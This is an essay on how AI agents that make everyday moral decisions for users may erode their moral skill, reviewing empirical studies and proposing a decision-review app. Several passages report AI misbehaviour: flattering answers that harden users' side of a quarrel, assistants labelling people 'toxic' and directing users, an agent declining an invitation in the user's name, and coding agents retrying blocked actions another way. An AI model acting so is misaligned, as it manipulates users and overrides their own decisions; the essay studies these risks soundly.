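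*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial that addresses this last point directly. It includes doctors with different levels of experience and tests for learning as well as deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, had told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the phenomenon. A trial planned in advance can record things the Polish centres had not, such as withdrawal times, so it should probably count for more than the Polish comparison of two seasons on the question of experienced doctors.

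### Learners who never built the skill

The evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, mainly because researchers could assign some learners to use AI and others to work without it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in secondary-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to generative AI solved more practice problems than classmates without it. When the researchers took the tool away, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

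Those students were practising material they did not yet know, and the tool did the part of the work that would have taught them. The experiment therefore shows never-skilling rather than skill loss. It may show only slower learning, because the students were tested soon after the lessons and could have caught up by the following year.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints instead of answers, and it largely prevented the harm. This is the most encouraging finding for people building tools for users like Ruth's son. Both versions used the same kind of AI on the same problems, but the hints left the solving to the students. Similarly, an agent that asked Ruth's son what he thought had upset his friend would leave more of the apology to him than one that drafted it.

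The benefits of hints may be small, though. Richardson and colleagues also describe a two-year trial that assigned whole groups of students to use, or not use, a tutor designed to coach rather than give answers. The gains were small, and no greater than those from ordinary practice software. In another trial they mention, with 704 learners, people who were told how they had been using their assistant later did better on their own. They note that, apart from the school experiment, no adequately large randomised trial has compared the two kinds of tool by what people can do afterwards without help.

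Adults can fail to learn in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, who had to complete a basic coding task. As Scientific American describes it, all of them could search the web and read instructions. Those who also had an AI assistant did worse on a test of what they had learned. The trial was small and covered a single session, so it can't show what happens over an engineer's career. It is relevant to moral deskilling because the participants already knew how to program but were new to this particular task.

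Ruth has declined invitations for twenty-five years, but she may never have had to tell a parent that he can no longer live alone, or decide how much of a brother's debt to pay. If the agent starts handling the messages about her father's care in the first week, she could fail to acquire a skill at forty-five, just as her son could at fifteen. So an app can't sort its users into experienced adults who need to maintain their skills and children who need to learn them. An adult who only needs to stay in practice at declining invitations may still need to learn how to handle a parent's illness.

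### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

In randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), 1,222 participants worked on mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension with or without AI help. Richardson and colleagues report that the help improved people's performance while they had it. After one session of 10 to 15 minutes, those who had received help solved fewer problems on their own, and in two of the three experiments they were more likely to give up. The summary does not include the size of the effect.

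People don't forget how to read a passage in fifteen minutes, and the participants weren't partway through a course that the assistant interrupted. The likeliest explanation is that the session changed how much effort seemed normal, so that unaided work felt slow and stopping felt reasonable. If so, the change in behaviour continues after people stop using the assistant, but perhaps only briefly. The trials can't show whether it would wear off within hours or, with daily use, become a habit that is hard to distinguish from lost ability.

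That possibility blurs an otherwise clear distinction, because moral skill includes acting as well as judging. Someone who could work out what her cousin needs, but who now gives up whenever a reply takes more than a minute of thought, still has the knowledge but doesn't use it to help her cousin. Whether to call that deskilling is partly a question of terminology, but it matters for testing. A researcher who examined Ruth in a quiet room, with a clear task and an hour to spare, might find her skill intact and miss the problem.

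### How far other skills resemble moral skill

These results might carry over to morality because both kinds of skill depend on practice, which was the first premise of the argument that Seth Lazar's group made. But moral decisions get less clear feedback. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, and a teacher can mark an equation, but Ruth's cousin may never say that she was hurt, and reasonable people could disagree about whether Ruth should have gone. Moral skill may therefore be slower to build. Any decline may also take longer to notice, since Ruth could go on making mistakes for a long time before she found out.

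Flying is a closer comparison than school mathematics. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises research by Casner and colleagues (2014) on pilots who fly with automation. Their manual skills stayed largely intact, but their thinking skills suffered: they were worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more.

If moral skill behaves like that, Ruth would keep the parts that resemble hand-flying. She could still write a kind message once she knew one was needed, but she would be more likely to lose the habit of noticing the need. For example, she might read "I'm finally turning forty, so no excuses this year" and register only a date. This is only an analogy, and pilots have instruments to watch, while Ruth has none to show her when someone feels neglected. Still, it suggests that an app which mostly asks users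 to choose between two responses, after pointing out what is at stake, would exercise the part of the skill that is less likely to fade.

Delegating moral decisions may also do less harm than delegating other tasks. The students in the mathematics experiment had few other chances to learn algebra, but, as Adam Poulsen pointed out in defence of delegation, people who hand over some moral decisions still make others all day long. We can't tell from the studies of doctors, pupils or programmers how much protection that gives.

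### Dishonesty by delegation

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis and colleagues studied how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report them. People cheated more when they delegated, especially when they could give the machine a loose goal, such as putting profit ahead of accuracy, without telling it to lie.

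Ruth's case seems similar. She would hesitate to tell her colleague that his unread draft was good, but she would readily tell her agent to keep things pleasant at work, which results in the same untruth without her having to write it. To show her part in it, a decision record would have to put the message next to the instruction that led to it.

But the experiments don't show that anyone became worse at telling right from wrong. They compare people who delegated with people who didn't, and the people who reported their own rolls were mostly honest, so presumably the delegators could have been too. The delegators knew that misreporting was wrong, or at least could easily have known, but using a machine put a comfortable distance between them and the misreporting. To find out whether delegating had weakened their moral skill, an experimenter would have to bring the same people back after months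 of it and have them report their own rolls. The existing result is a reason to worry about what agents do in people's names, even if nobody's moral skill has declined.

### How often people hand over value judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers are at Anthropic. The team used software that sorts and summarises conversations so that researchers need not read them. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which has three forms. A person's beliefs may become inaccurate, their value judgements may stop reflecting their own values, or their actions may go against those values.

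Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into thinking economic needs should come first, when she had cared about the trees. Or she might see the forest's importance and care about it, but be short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, and send one that doesn't express her views. Ruth's agent does something very close to this third case every day.

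Sharma and colleagues rated whether "a user delegates moral and normative value judgments to the AI assistant". They call this a potential for distortion because a transcript seldom shows whether the person's values or actions changed. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe problems they rated, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so severe delegation of value judgements must be rarer still. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and how to live.

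The rates were low, but some assistants called people outside the conversation "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told users what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the users. In other conversations, users asked assistants to write romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seem to have sent them as written. Some came back and expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

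The rate of "fewer than one in a thousand" is low partly because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with values, so it is not an estimate of how much people will delegate to agents. More importantly, a person who asks a chatbot for a moral verdict has at least noticed a moral question and typed it out. Ruth's agent declined the dinner without any conversation about it. The kind of delegation that worries philosophers most would not appear in data like these.

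Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have measured skill. They define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, so the woman who sends the wrong comment about the forest may be fully able to write the right one. They add that losing a skill disempowers people only when the skill was part of seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters or acting on it. Their example of a loss that doesn't is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Moral skill meets the condition, so they would presumably count its loss as serious. But they couldn't detect that loss in their data, because privacy rules limited them to single conversations. They couldn't tell whether one person asked for verdicts every day or a hundred people asked once, let alone whether anyone's own verdicts got worse.

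Sharma and colleagues looked for change over time across all users, in conversations on which people had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. People may have been handing over more, or different people may have started to send feedback. They leave the cause open.

Their most awkward finding for app makers is that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. A company that tuned its agent, or its review app, to please people in the moment could therefore make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores rose.

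### Flattering advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattering AI answers, which users tend to like. In their experiments, people discussed a personal conflict with an AI system. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the quarrel, than those whose answers didn't simply take their side.

This is closer to deskilling than the die rolls are, because the person's own judgement changed and the effect lasted at least until the conversation was over. But it still falls some way short, because someone who has heard a one-sided account of her quarrel may judge that quarrel badly and still judge the next one as well as she ever did. A friend who always agrees with her could have the same effect in an afternoon, and we wouldn't say she had lost a skill.

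Someone who consulted a flattering AI after every quarrel for years would probably be mis-skilled, because she would be practising finding reasons why the other side should apologise. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as Teammate*, an article on medical training, that mis-skilling can pass for genuine learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence stopped tracking whether they were correct.

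So an app that made Ruth think about more of her decisions could do harm if it also reassured her about them. Suppose the record gives "you've been very generous with your time lately" as the reason for refusing her cousin. Every Sunday she would practise judging in her own favour.

### A literature made mostly of arguments

Research on moral deskilling itself is largely philosophical. Vallor's drone supervisors, Hovd's helicopter pilot, the commander described by Wood and Rebera, and the court imagined by Lazar's group are all examples used in arguments. They can show that moral skill could be lost or that the loss would matter, but not that it has happened or how long it takes.

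Few studies have measured AI's effects even on thinking in general. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) mapped 937 papers about harm to attention, memory, reasoning and similar abilities. Of the 584 that reported data, only 21 were about AI tools. The rest dealt with older technology such as smartphones and social media. The AI papers mainly examined critical thinking and creativity, mostly in adults or university students, and relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

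Žnidarič and colleagues collected only papers about harm and did not assess their quality, so their totals can't show whether AI is harmful on balance. They finished searching in August 2025, and the number of AI studies has certainly grown since. They searched for effects on cognition, so their totals are not a count of studies on moral skill either. Anyone drawing conclusions about moral judgement from their review's general findings on AI and thinking had only 21 papers with data to start from, most of them based on self-reports.

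AI researchers have contributed little to this research. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for mentions of different risks. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, it found ten on threats to thinking and mental health. It found none on deskilling in any year it covered. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere. Still, many of the people who build assistants present their work at these conferences.

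None of the studies of moral conduct described above followed the same people over months or years of delegating, though other research may have tracked moral skill over time in a different setting. According to Richardson and colleagues, there is also no randomised trial yet that has followed even the ordinary learning and reasoning abilities they discuss over the years in which people develop them. A company that claimed its app prevented long-term moral deskilling would be claiming to prevent something that these studies have not yet observed.

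Asking users won't fill the gap. Tsim and colleagues describe a study in which 157 first-year medical students took histories from simulated patients and examined them, and between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done. Other research they cite found that as people relied more on AI, they became worse at catching its errors but stayed just as confident. Those findings come from students and technical tasks, where a person can at least look up the right answer afterwards. Ruth could sincerely tell a researcher that she is as thoughtful about her family as she ever was, because she has no way of knowing about the dinners she wasn't told of.

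## Choosing which decisions to ask about, report or leave to the machine

Ruth can't review a dinner she never hears about, but if her agent makes 200 small decisions a week, reading all of them would use up much of the time it saves her. So the app should ask her about some decisions before the agent acts and report others afterwards. The agent can handle the rest without telling her, though they should stay in the decision record in case she wants to look.

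### Criteria for sorting

A decision's effect on other people matters most, because they had no say in Ruth's choice to use an agent. Conflict between Ruth's values matters too. She cares about both rest and her family, and an instruction to keep weeknights free doesn't tell the agent which should come first. An agent can look for conflicts by checking whether two of her instructions, or an instruction and her past behaviour, lead to different answers. It will miss any conflict that involves a value she has never mentioned.

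Reversibility mostly affects when Ruth should hear about a decision. If she can easily undo it, a report afterwards is enough. But undoing a decision here takes more than it does in software, where a system only has to return to its earlier state. If Ruth finds the refusal in time, she can still go to the dinner, but the cousin has already read it. If a message can't be undone once someone has read it, almost no message is reversible, and an app that relied on reversibility alone would ask her about every thank-you note.

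Novelty helps identify which decisions the agent should ask Ruth about. When a decision is the first of its kind, she has given the agent nothing to base it on. She may also have no skill at it yet, as with the messages about her father's care, so leaving it to the agent risks both a mistake and never-skilling, in which she never develops the skill.

The last criterion is value as practice, meaning how much Ruth would learn or keep up by deciding for herself.

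Some evidence suggests that people already use two of these criteria. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines the moments when a coding agent asks permission to act. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Interviewees cared whether they could recover from a mistake, and one relied on backups for that reason. These are people's own accounts of how they handle files and system settings. They don't show how anyone sorts decisions about relatives, so the case for the other three criteria rests on argument.

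A workable first rule is to ask Ruth beforehand when a decision affects someone else, she can't take it back, and it is either new or sets two of her values against each other. If it affects someone else but doesn't meet the other conditions, the app reports it. Her week would then look like this:

| Decision | What bears on it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Praising the colleague's unread draft | He may rely on it; kindness conflicts with honesty | Ask first |
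| Declining the cousin's dinner | The cousin will read the refusal; rest conflicts with family | Ask first |
| Giving £10 to the sponsored run | Affects a friend; much like her earlier gifts | Report |
| Archiving the flood appeal | Affects strangers; she can still give next week | Report |
| Buying the kettle from the cheapest seller | She can return it | Leave alone, unless she has said she prefers local shops |

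If the app asks Ruth first, it has to hold the reply until she answers, so it needs a plan for when she doesn't. Her colleague may need comments on his draft by noon. The agent could tell him that she hasn't read it yet, which is true and commits her to nothing. It shouldn't take her silence as permission to send the praise.

Perhaps some decisions shouldn't go to an agent at all. In the permission survey, 59% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so Ruth has given hers more access than most of them would.

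### Why practice conflicts with convenience

Four of the criteria pick out decisions that the agent might get wrong or where a mistake would be serious. Giving Ruth practice is a reason to ask her about decisions the agent would get right. If she answers a neighbour's ordinary invitation herself, the neighbour gets much the same reply as the agent would have sent, and she loses a few minutes.

The conflict gets worse as the agent improves. As it learns Ruth's habits, fewer cases are doubtful, so an app that asks her only about doubtful cases asks less often. Once the agent is very good, Ruth hardly decides anything. A builder who measures success by how seldom the app interrupts her will see this as progress.

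One remedy is a time allowance that doesn't depend on how good the agent is. Ruth might set aside ten minutes a week, which the app would fill with ordinary decisions. Her son would need a larger allowance, because he is still learning from ordinary decisions. Ruth should also be able to set hers to zero in a hard month without getting nagging reminders.

### Sorting by what the user decided before

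Someone or something has to apply the criteria to each decision. Ruth could write rules in advance, but people don't seem to do this well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving actions one at a time or having a model review them. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask". But this didn't protect them much either, because they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

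Software could instead work out the rules from Ruth's earlier choices. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ARIEL that does this for privacy. When a restaurant wants a phone number to confirm a booking, for example, ARIEL checks whether the user's past decisions settle the matter. If they do, it shares or withholds the number by itself. If they don't, it asks the user.

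1. ARIEL describes each request in five fields: the kind of data, whose data it is, who would send it, who would receive it, and the purpose or conditions.
2. In advance, a language model ranks the possible entries in every field except the person whose data it is. Kinds of data run from least to most sensitive, for example, and recipients from most to least trusted. The model bases the rankings on this user's past decisions and fills gaps with general social norms.
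3. When a new request arrives, ARIEL finds past requests that match it in all the fields or all but one.
4. It compares the entries that differ. If the user allowed the past request and the new one is no riskier, that counts as a vote to share. If the user refused the past request and the new one is at least as risky, that counts as a vote to withhold. Otherwise the past request has no vote.
5. The majority wins. If there are no votes, or a tie, ARIEL asks the user.

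Suppose a user once let the agent give a bank her full Social Security number to open an account. If the bank now wants only part of the number for the same purpose, her earlier permission covers it. But if she had allowed only part of the number, that decision wouldn't count either way when the bank wanted all of it, and ARIEL might have to ask her before sharing the rest.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on surveys in which people had judged many data-sharing scenarios. They gave it 60 of each person's answers and had it predict ten others. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the system approves most of what the person would approve and little else. In the best case, which used GPT-5 on questions about students' data, ARIEL scored 84.8%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary prompt.

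That comparison leaves out the requests each method declined to decide. ARIEL passed back 1,417 of the 3,020 requests, nearly half, while the ordinary prompt passed back 59. On a second set of questions, about smart-home assistants, ARIEL passed back about a quarter. Flemings and colleagues found that the ordinary prompt scored 82.0% on the student-data requests that ARIEL did decide, so most of ARIEL's advantage came from recognising which requests to pass back. That ability is the more useful one for a review app, but people may not find a privacy assistant very helpful if it asks them about half of all requests.

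The logic only partly applies to Ruth's invitations. The fields might be who is inviting her, the kind of event, the evening and the distance. If she had refused a close friend's dinner on a Tuesday, the system could infer that she would refuse a neighbour's. But none of those fields records that the person inviting her is "turning forty and just divorced", so the system would make the inference anyway. The builder could add a field for what is going on in the other person's life, and another for how often Ruth has refused them. But each field added to capture something morally relevant gives invitations another way to differ, so fewer past decisions match and the system has to leave more of the decisions to Ruth.

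### When the user's values change

Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that ARIEL cannot detect when a user's preferences have changed. They also couldn't have tested such detection with their data, because each person had answered a single questionnaire.

Suppose Ruth refused twelve weeknight dinners when her son was small, but now wants more company and accepts the next one herself. If the system counts votes as ARIEL does, and all thirteen decisions are relevant to the following invitation, it declines because there are twelve refusals and one acceptance. She would have to accept twelve dinners in all before the votes tied and the system asked her again. She might never reach twelve, because an agent that declines invitations based on her old refusals gives her few chances to accept.

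Flemings and colleagues mention the better rule of asking the user whenever past decisions conflict. Ruth's first acceptance would then be enough for the agent to ask her again. The builder could also let old decisions expire after a year or so. Neither change helps if her values have shifted but she hasn't yet acted on the new ones, because her recorded decisions would still be consistent. For that case, Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally asking the user to confirm what the agent would have done.

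Past approvals may also be poor evidence of what someone wanted at the time. A third of those who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. The danger is greater in a review app, which produces approvals by design. If Ruth is tired one Sunday and taps "confirm" fifteen times, a system like ARIEL could treat those taps as fifteen precedents for deciding without her. It would be safer for the system to learn only from decisions she made before seeing the agent's answer and from the agent's answers that she changed.

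### Leaving the choice to the assistant

The builder could skip the logic and rely on the agent's language model to identify which decisions belong to Ruth. How well this works depends heavily on the model. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models would hand important decisions back to the user. Another model wrote 500 messages in which an imaginary person asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The assistants consistently handed the decision back in early trials, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons why the assistant should decide, such as the person's stress.

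A separate model marked the answers, taking off points for each fault. The average score was 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical answer expressed some hesitation about deciding but still recommended a course of action.

The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold. But scores varied widely even within one company, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5%. A builder who replaced one with the other to save money could change which decisions reach Ruth, even if the rest of the app stayed the same.

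A high score also wouldn't show that a model is good at sorting decisions. The imaginary user has already recognised a big decision and typed it out, and the test ends after one reply. Ruth's agent has to notice, unprompted, that a dinner invitation is worth asking about. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the scores to rank models, partly because people disagree about what supports a person's agency. An exhausted person who wants a straight recommendation, for example, may not feel that a refusal respects her.

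The developers' documents support the user's right to decide but leave it largely to judgement which decisions an agent should ask about, report or make alone. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, calls for controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details on their own while carefully controlling effects in the real world. When the agent declined the cousin, it was filling in a detail of the weeknight rule, but the refusal also had a real-world effect. OpenAI revised the specification on 18 August 2026. The summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers matters such as teenagers' relationships with the assistant and false premises in questions,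 but not which decisions an agent should return to its user.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. An unofficial *Glossary* of it explains autonomy as respecting people's right to make informed decisions about things "within their life and purview". Both the cousin's dinner and the kettle are within Ruth's purview, but she doesn't want to hear about the kettle. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the company generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, because models must cope with unforeseen situations, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours. That approach might well help an agent spot an exception like the fortieth birthday. It also makes it harder for the builder to predict what the agent will ask about, so the app needs its own minimum list of decisions that always go to Ruth.

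### How much supervision people will put up with

All these methods can reduce mistakes by asking Ruth more often, so the builder needs to know how many questions people will tolerate. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied 73,093 first-person Reddit posts from January to April 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model labelled each post with the value at stake, such as autonomy, affordability or privacy, and whether the writer described it as met.

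People were mostly content with what the agent delivered. The value was met in 67.7% of posts about how well it did the task and in 76.1% of posts about time. It was met in 29.4% of posts about the work of watching, checking and managing the agent, and in less than half of these posts for each of the six groups of values that Ma and colleagues compared.

The contrast probably exaggerates people's dislike of supervision. Someone who finds an agent easy to supervise has little reason to write about it, so a category for supervision effort will fill up with complaints. The posts also came from early adopters, and one person who complained often could be counted many times. When Ma and colleagues grouped posts by the part of the agent under discussion, the value was met in about 68% of those about approval points and chances to step in, compared with 55% overall, so people may want a say even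 if they resent the work of supervising.

The form that work takes seems to matter a great deal. Ma and colleagues distinguish a gate, a record and a request. A gate is a limit that someone sets once, such as one user's rule that an agent could send nothing without a human. A record is something to read afterwards. A request interrupts a task until someone answers. The complaints were mainly about requests, especially those that reopened something the user had already approved or appeared where the user couldn't answer. One person's agent kept asking for permission to do what that person had just told it to do.

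For Ruth, this favours reports over questions wherever a report is enough, and asking any questions in the chat she already uses. Ma and colleagues also recommend that an approval last for everything within its scope. That is good advice for a coding task but risky for moral decisions. The weeknight rule was such an approval, and it covered the cousin's dinner, so a system that never reopened approvals would have applied the rule there without reconsidering it. The app could keep Ruth's approvals in force for routine cases until a set date, and reopen them earlier when something about a case is new.

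### Sampling the decisions left alone

However the app sorts decisions, it will sometimes leave to the machine one that Ruth would have wanted to make. It can't find these mistakes by checking its work with the same criteria. If the criteria don't cover birthdays, for example, the check will miss them too.

In its project description for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Lazar's group proposed that AI systems seek human input on a random sample of "the different kinds of decisions being made". The group described the idea in one sentence and didn't test it, but it suits a review app. A random sample can include mistakes that the sorter's criteria would miss, and it also gives Ruth ordinary cases to practise on.

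A plain random draw from the agent's decisions in Ruth's week would mostly contain whatever it does most often, which might be shopping and calendar entries. Drawing separately from messages, money and appointments would ensure she sees some of each.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions in a week. The app asks Ruth about 3 beforehand and reports 12 afterwards, which leaves 185. It also shows her 9 of those, picked at random. Suppose also that 4 of the 185 were moral decisions that the app should have brought to her.

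To find the chance that the sample misses all four, place them one at a time among the 185 decisions, of which 176 are outside the sample. The first is outside it with probability 176/185. If so, 175 of the remaining 184 places are outside it, and so on:

(176 × 175 × 174 × 173) ÷ (185 × 184 × 183 × 182) ≈ 0.818

So the sample contains at least one of the four mistakes in about 18% of weeks. If the app makes four such mistakes every week and draws a fresh sample each time, the chance of missing them all for ten weeks is 0.818^10, or about 13%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 87%.

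The samples would still miss most of the mistakes. Over ten weeks there would be 40, and on average the samples would contain about two of them. The chance that the cousin's dinner would turn up is 9 in 185, or just under 5%. Ruth can learn from sampling that the app is overlooking things, but she is unlikely to catch any particular mistake that way.

The calculation also assumes that Ruth recognises every mistake she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the weekly chance falls to about 9% and the ten-week chance to about 63%. A person whose moral skill has declined will find fewer errors, so the app will look more reliable as her skill gets worse.

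A clean result also doesn't rule out mistakes. If Ruth carefully checked all 90 decisions sampled over ten weeks and found nothing wrong, the app could still be overlooking as many as six a week, at the usual 95% confidence level.

At 30 seconds each, the 24 decisions she sees would take 12 minutes a week, and reading all 200 would take 100 minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to check a donation, but probably not enough to decide whether to go to a dinner. If the three decisions she makes beforehand take five minutes each, her weekly total is about 25 minutes.

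Checking 30 decisions instead of 9 would raise her weekly chance of catching a mistake to about 51%, but the sample alone would then take 15 minutes. Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely takes less time. Suppose 35 of the 185 decisions are messages to people she knows, and all four mistakes are among them. If the app draws six of its nine items from those messages and three from everything else, the weekly chance is about 55%, and the sample still takes four and a half minutes. The other three items are worth keeping in case the builder has guessed wrong about where the mistakes are.

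### Signs that the sorting is wrong

The clearest sign is that Ruth finds decisions in the random sample that she would have made differently or wanted to make herself. The app should then find out whether she objects to that one decision or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend the same distinction for coding agents, which can respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. If Ruth says the agent shouldn't have declined her cousin's invitation, she may object to declining this dinner, to declining family dinners in general, or to the weeknight rule. If she means something broader and the app records only an objection to this dinner, it will make the same mistake again.

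If Ruth often wants to reverse decisions in the weekly report and finds that it is too late, the app is reporting things it should have asked about. It is harder to tell when the app asks too much. Ruth would confirm nearly everything, but she would also do that if the agent were choosing well or her attention were fading. A two-second answer to a question about her father's care suggests that she has stopped reading, but if the question was about a birthday card, it may not have been worth asking.

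The pattern of questions can also reveal a bad shortcut. If all three questions each week are about money, the app may be using price to judge moral importance. It would then ask about a £300 washing machine but never about a refusal that cost nothing.

Complaints from other people are valuable because they don't depend on Ruth's attention. If the cousin writes back, hurt, the app should show Ruth the reply with the decision that caused it, and ask her about similar invitations in future. The families in the flood appeal can't complain to her, however, and the reports and the sample will never include a decision not to act unless the builder counts such decisions among the 185.

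## Showing people what was decided, and how they respond in the first weeks

Suppose the app's sorting missed the cousin's dinner, so Ruth first hears of it in the Sunday report. A careless builder might give it this entry in the decision record:

> **Calendar.** Declined 1 invitation (Wednesday dinner) so that you can rest after a busy month. *Confirm* / *Change*

All of that may be true, but Ruth can't judge the decision from it. She can't see who invited her or what the occasion was, and the flattering reason reaches her before she has had a thought of her own. A better entry would look like this:

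| Part of the entry | What Ruth sees |
|---|---|
| What arrived | Your cousin, Tuesday, 9:12: "I'm finally turning forty, so no excuses this year. Dinner at mine next Wednesday?" |
| What the agent did | Declined at 9:13, in your name. (Tap to read the reply.) |
| Who is affected | Your cousin. She read the reply on Tuesday and hasn't answered. |
| What it could have done instead | Accept, as you were free that evening, or leave the message for you. |
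| Why | Your instruction of 3 March, "keep weeknights free". The agent has declined 31 invitations under it, 3 of them from her. |
| What you can still do | The dinner is in three days. You can write to her or change the instruction. You can't unsend the refusal. |

The app shows the cousin's own words first and doesn't highlight "forty", because noticing it is the part of the skill Ruth most needs to practise.

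The rejected alternatives are the hardest part to supply. An ordinary activity log records only what happened, so the agent has to save its options when it chooses. If a language model fills them in later, on Sunday, it may invent alternatives that make the choice look good, such as going to the dinner and being too tired for work on Thursday. The option "Leave the message for you" belongs on nearly every entry, because Ruth could nearly always have decided for herself.

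The app could record decisions not to act by creating an entry whenever somebody asks Ruth for something and the agent doesn't provide it. The flood appeal would then appear as "Archived without a gift or a reply. The appeal is open until the 30th."

### Features that agents already have

Builders can copy much of this from existing software. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified six recurring patterns in their interfaces. The table applies each pattern to Ruth's agent and gives a weakness the researchers point out.

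| Pattern | What it could mean for Ruth | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | The "what the agent did" and "why" lines | Too much detail swamps people, and too little leaves them unable to oversee anything |
| Ways to interrupt the agent or take over | She stops a reply before it goes out and writes her own | It may be unclear what should happen to a step already under way |
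| Watch mode, in which the agent handles sensitive material only under supervision | The agent deals with messages about her father only while she is looking | People who are supposed to be watching may not pay attention |
| Rules the user can write | "Always ask me about family" | Rules can be ambiguous, and an agent may nudge people towards approving |
| Memory the user can inspect and edit | She finds a note that she dislikes family dinners, and deletes it | Developers can bury it deep in a menu |
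| Sandboxes, which wall off the agent's activity, with a display of whether the wall is intact | Little, since a refusal has to reach the cousin to work at all | A poor measure could make a leaky sandbox look safe |

Feng and colleagues looked for features that regulators could require and didn't test any of them on users. A builder can learn from their list what is feasible, but not what would keep Ruth involved.

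The entry should link to whatever the agent has noted about Ruth that bears on the choice, and she should be able to edit those notes. A builder could easily leave this out, because the notes aren't decisions. But if the agent has concluded from 31 refusals that Ruth prefers to be alone, correcting the reply to the cousin won't change that conclusion, which will affect the next invitation.

### Recording the decision to stay silent

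None of the six patterns specifically covers decisions not to act. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents SpotMe, a research prototype that records some of these decisions. SpotMe is a browser extension that monitors someone exploring a public website of data on deaths involving US police. Every 15 seconds, it sends a language model the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech and mouse activity. The model then chooses to stay silent, ask if the person wants help, or help straight away.

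Users can look up these choices in an audit panel. Suppose someone says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people when the chart shows 35%, and SpotMe corrects them. The panel would list the figure on the chart, the figure the person said, the position of the cursor, and how the risk of interrupting compared with the risk of leaving the mistake alone. When SpotMe could have helped but didn't, the panel shows whether the evidence was too weak, the benefit too small, the interruption too disruptive or the help ruled out by the user's settings. To keep the list short, SpotMe adds an entry only when something has changed. Ruth's record should do the same, because repeated entries about a single unanswered appeal could fill a page.

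Khan and colleagues tried SpotMe with 16 people in sessions of about 90 minutes. Three had thought SpotMe was silent because it was slow or was waiting to be asked, but after reading the panel they described the silences as decisions. All 16 gave at least 5 out of 7 to the statement that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked.

People could understand a decision and still disagree with it. Five participants disputed a decision or part of the justification. Five also wanted to know how the software had drawn conclusions about them from what it sensed, and one asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" Ruth could ask the same about "so that you can rest after a busy month". An entry that includes a claim about her state of mind should also show the evidence for it.

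The researchers introduced the panel and asked people to explore it, so the study can't show whether Ruth would open hers unprompted on a Sunday evening. Silence also matters more in her case, because the charity gets no gift if the agent archives the flood appeal, whereas a SpotMe user just carries on exploring.

One participant imagined using SpotMe as "a study tool" by working through a task without its help and then checking what it would have contributed. That is closer to practising a skill than reading a list of finished decisions is.

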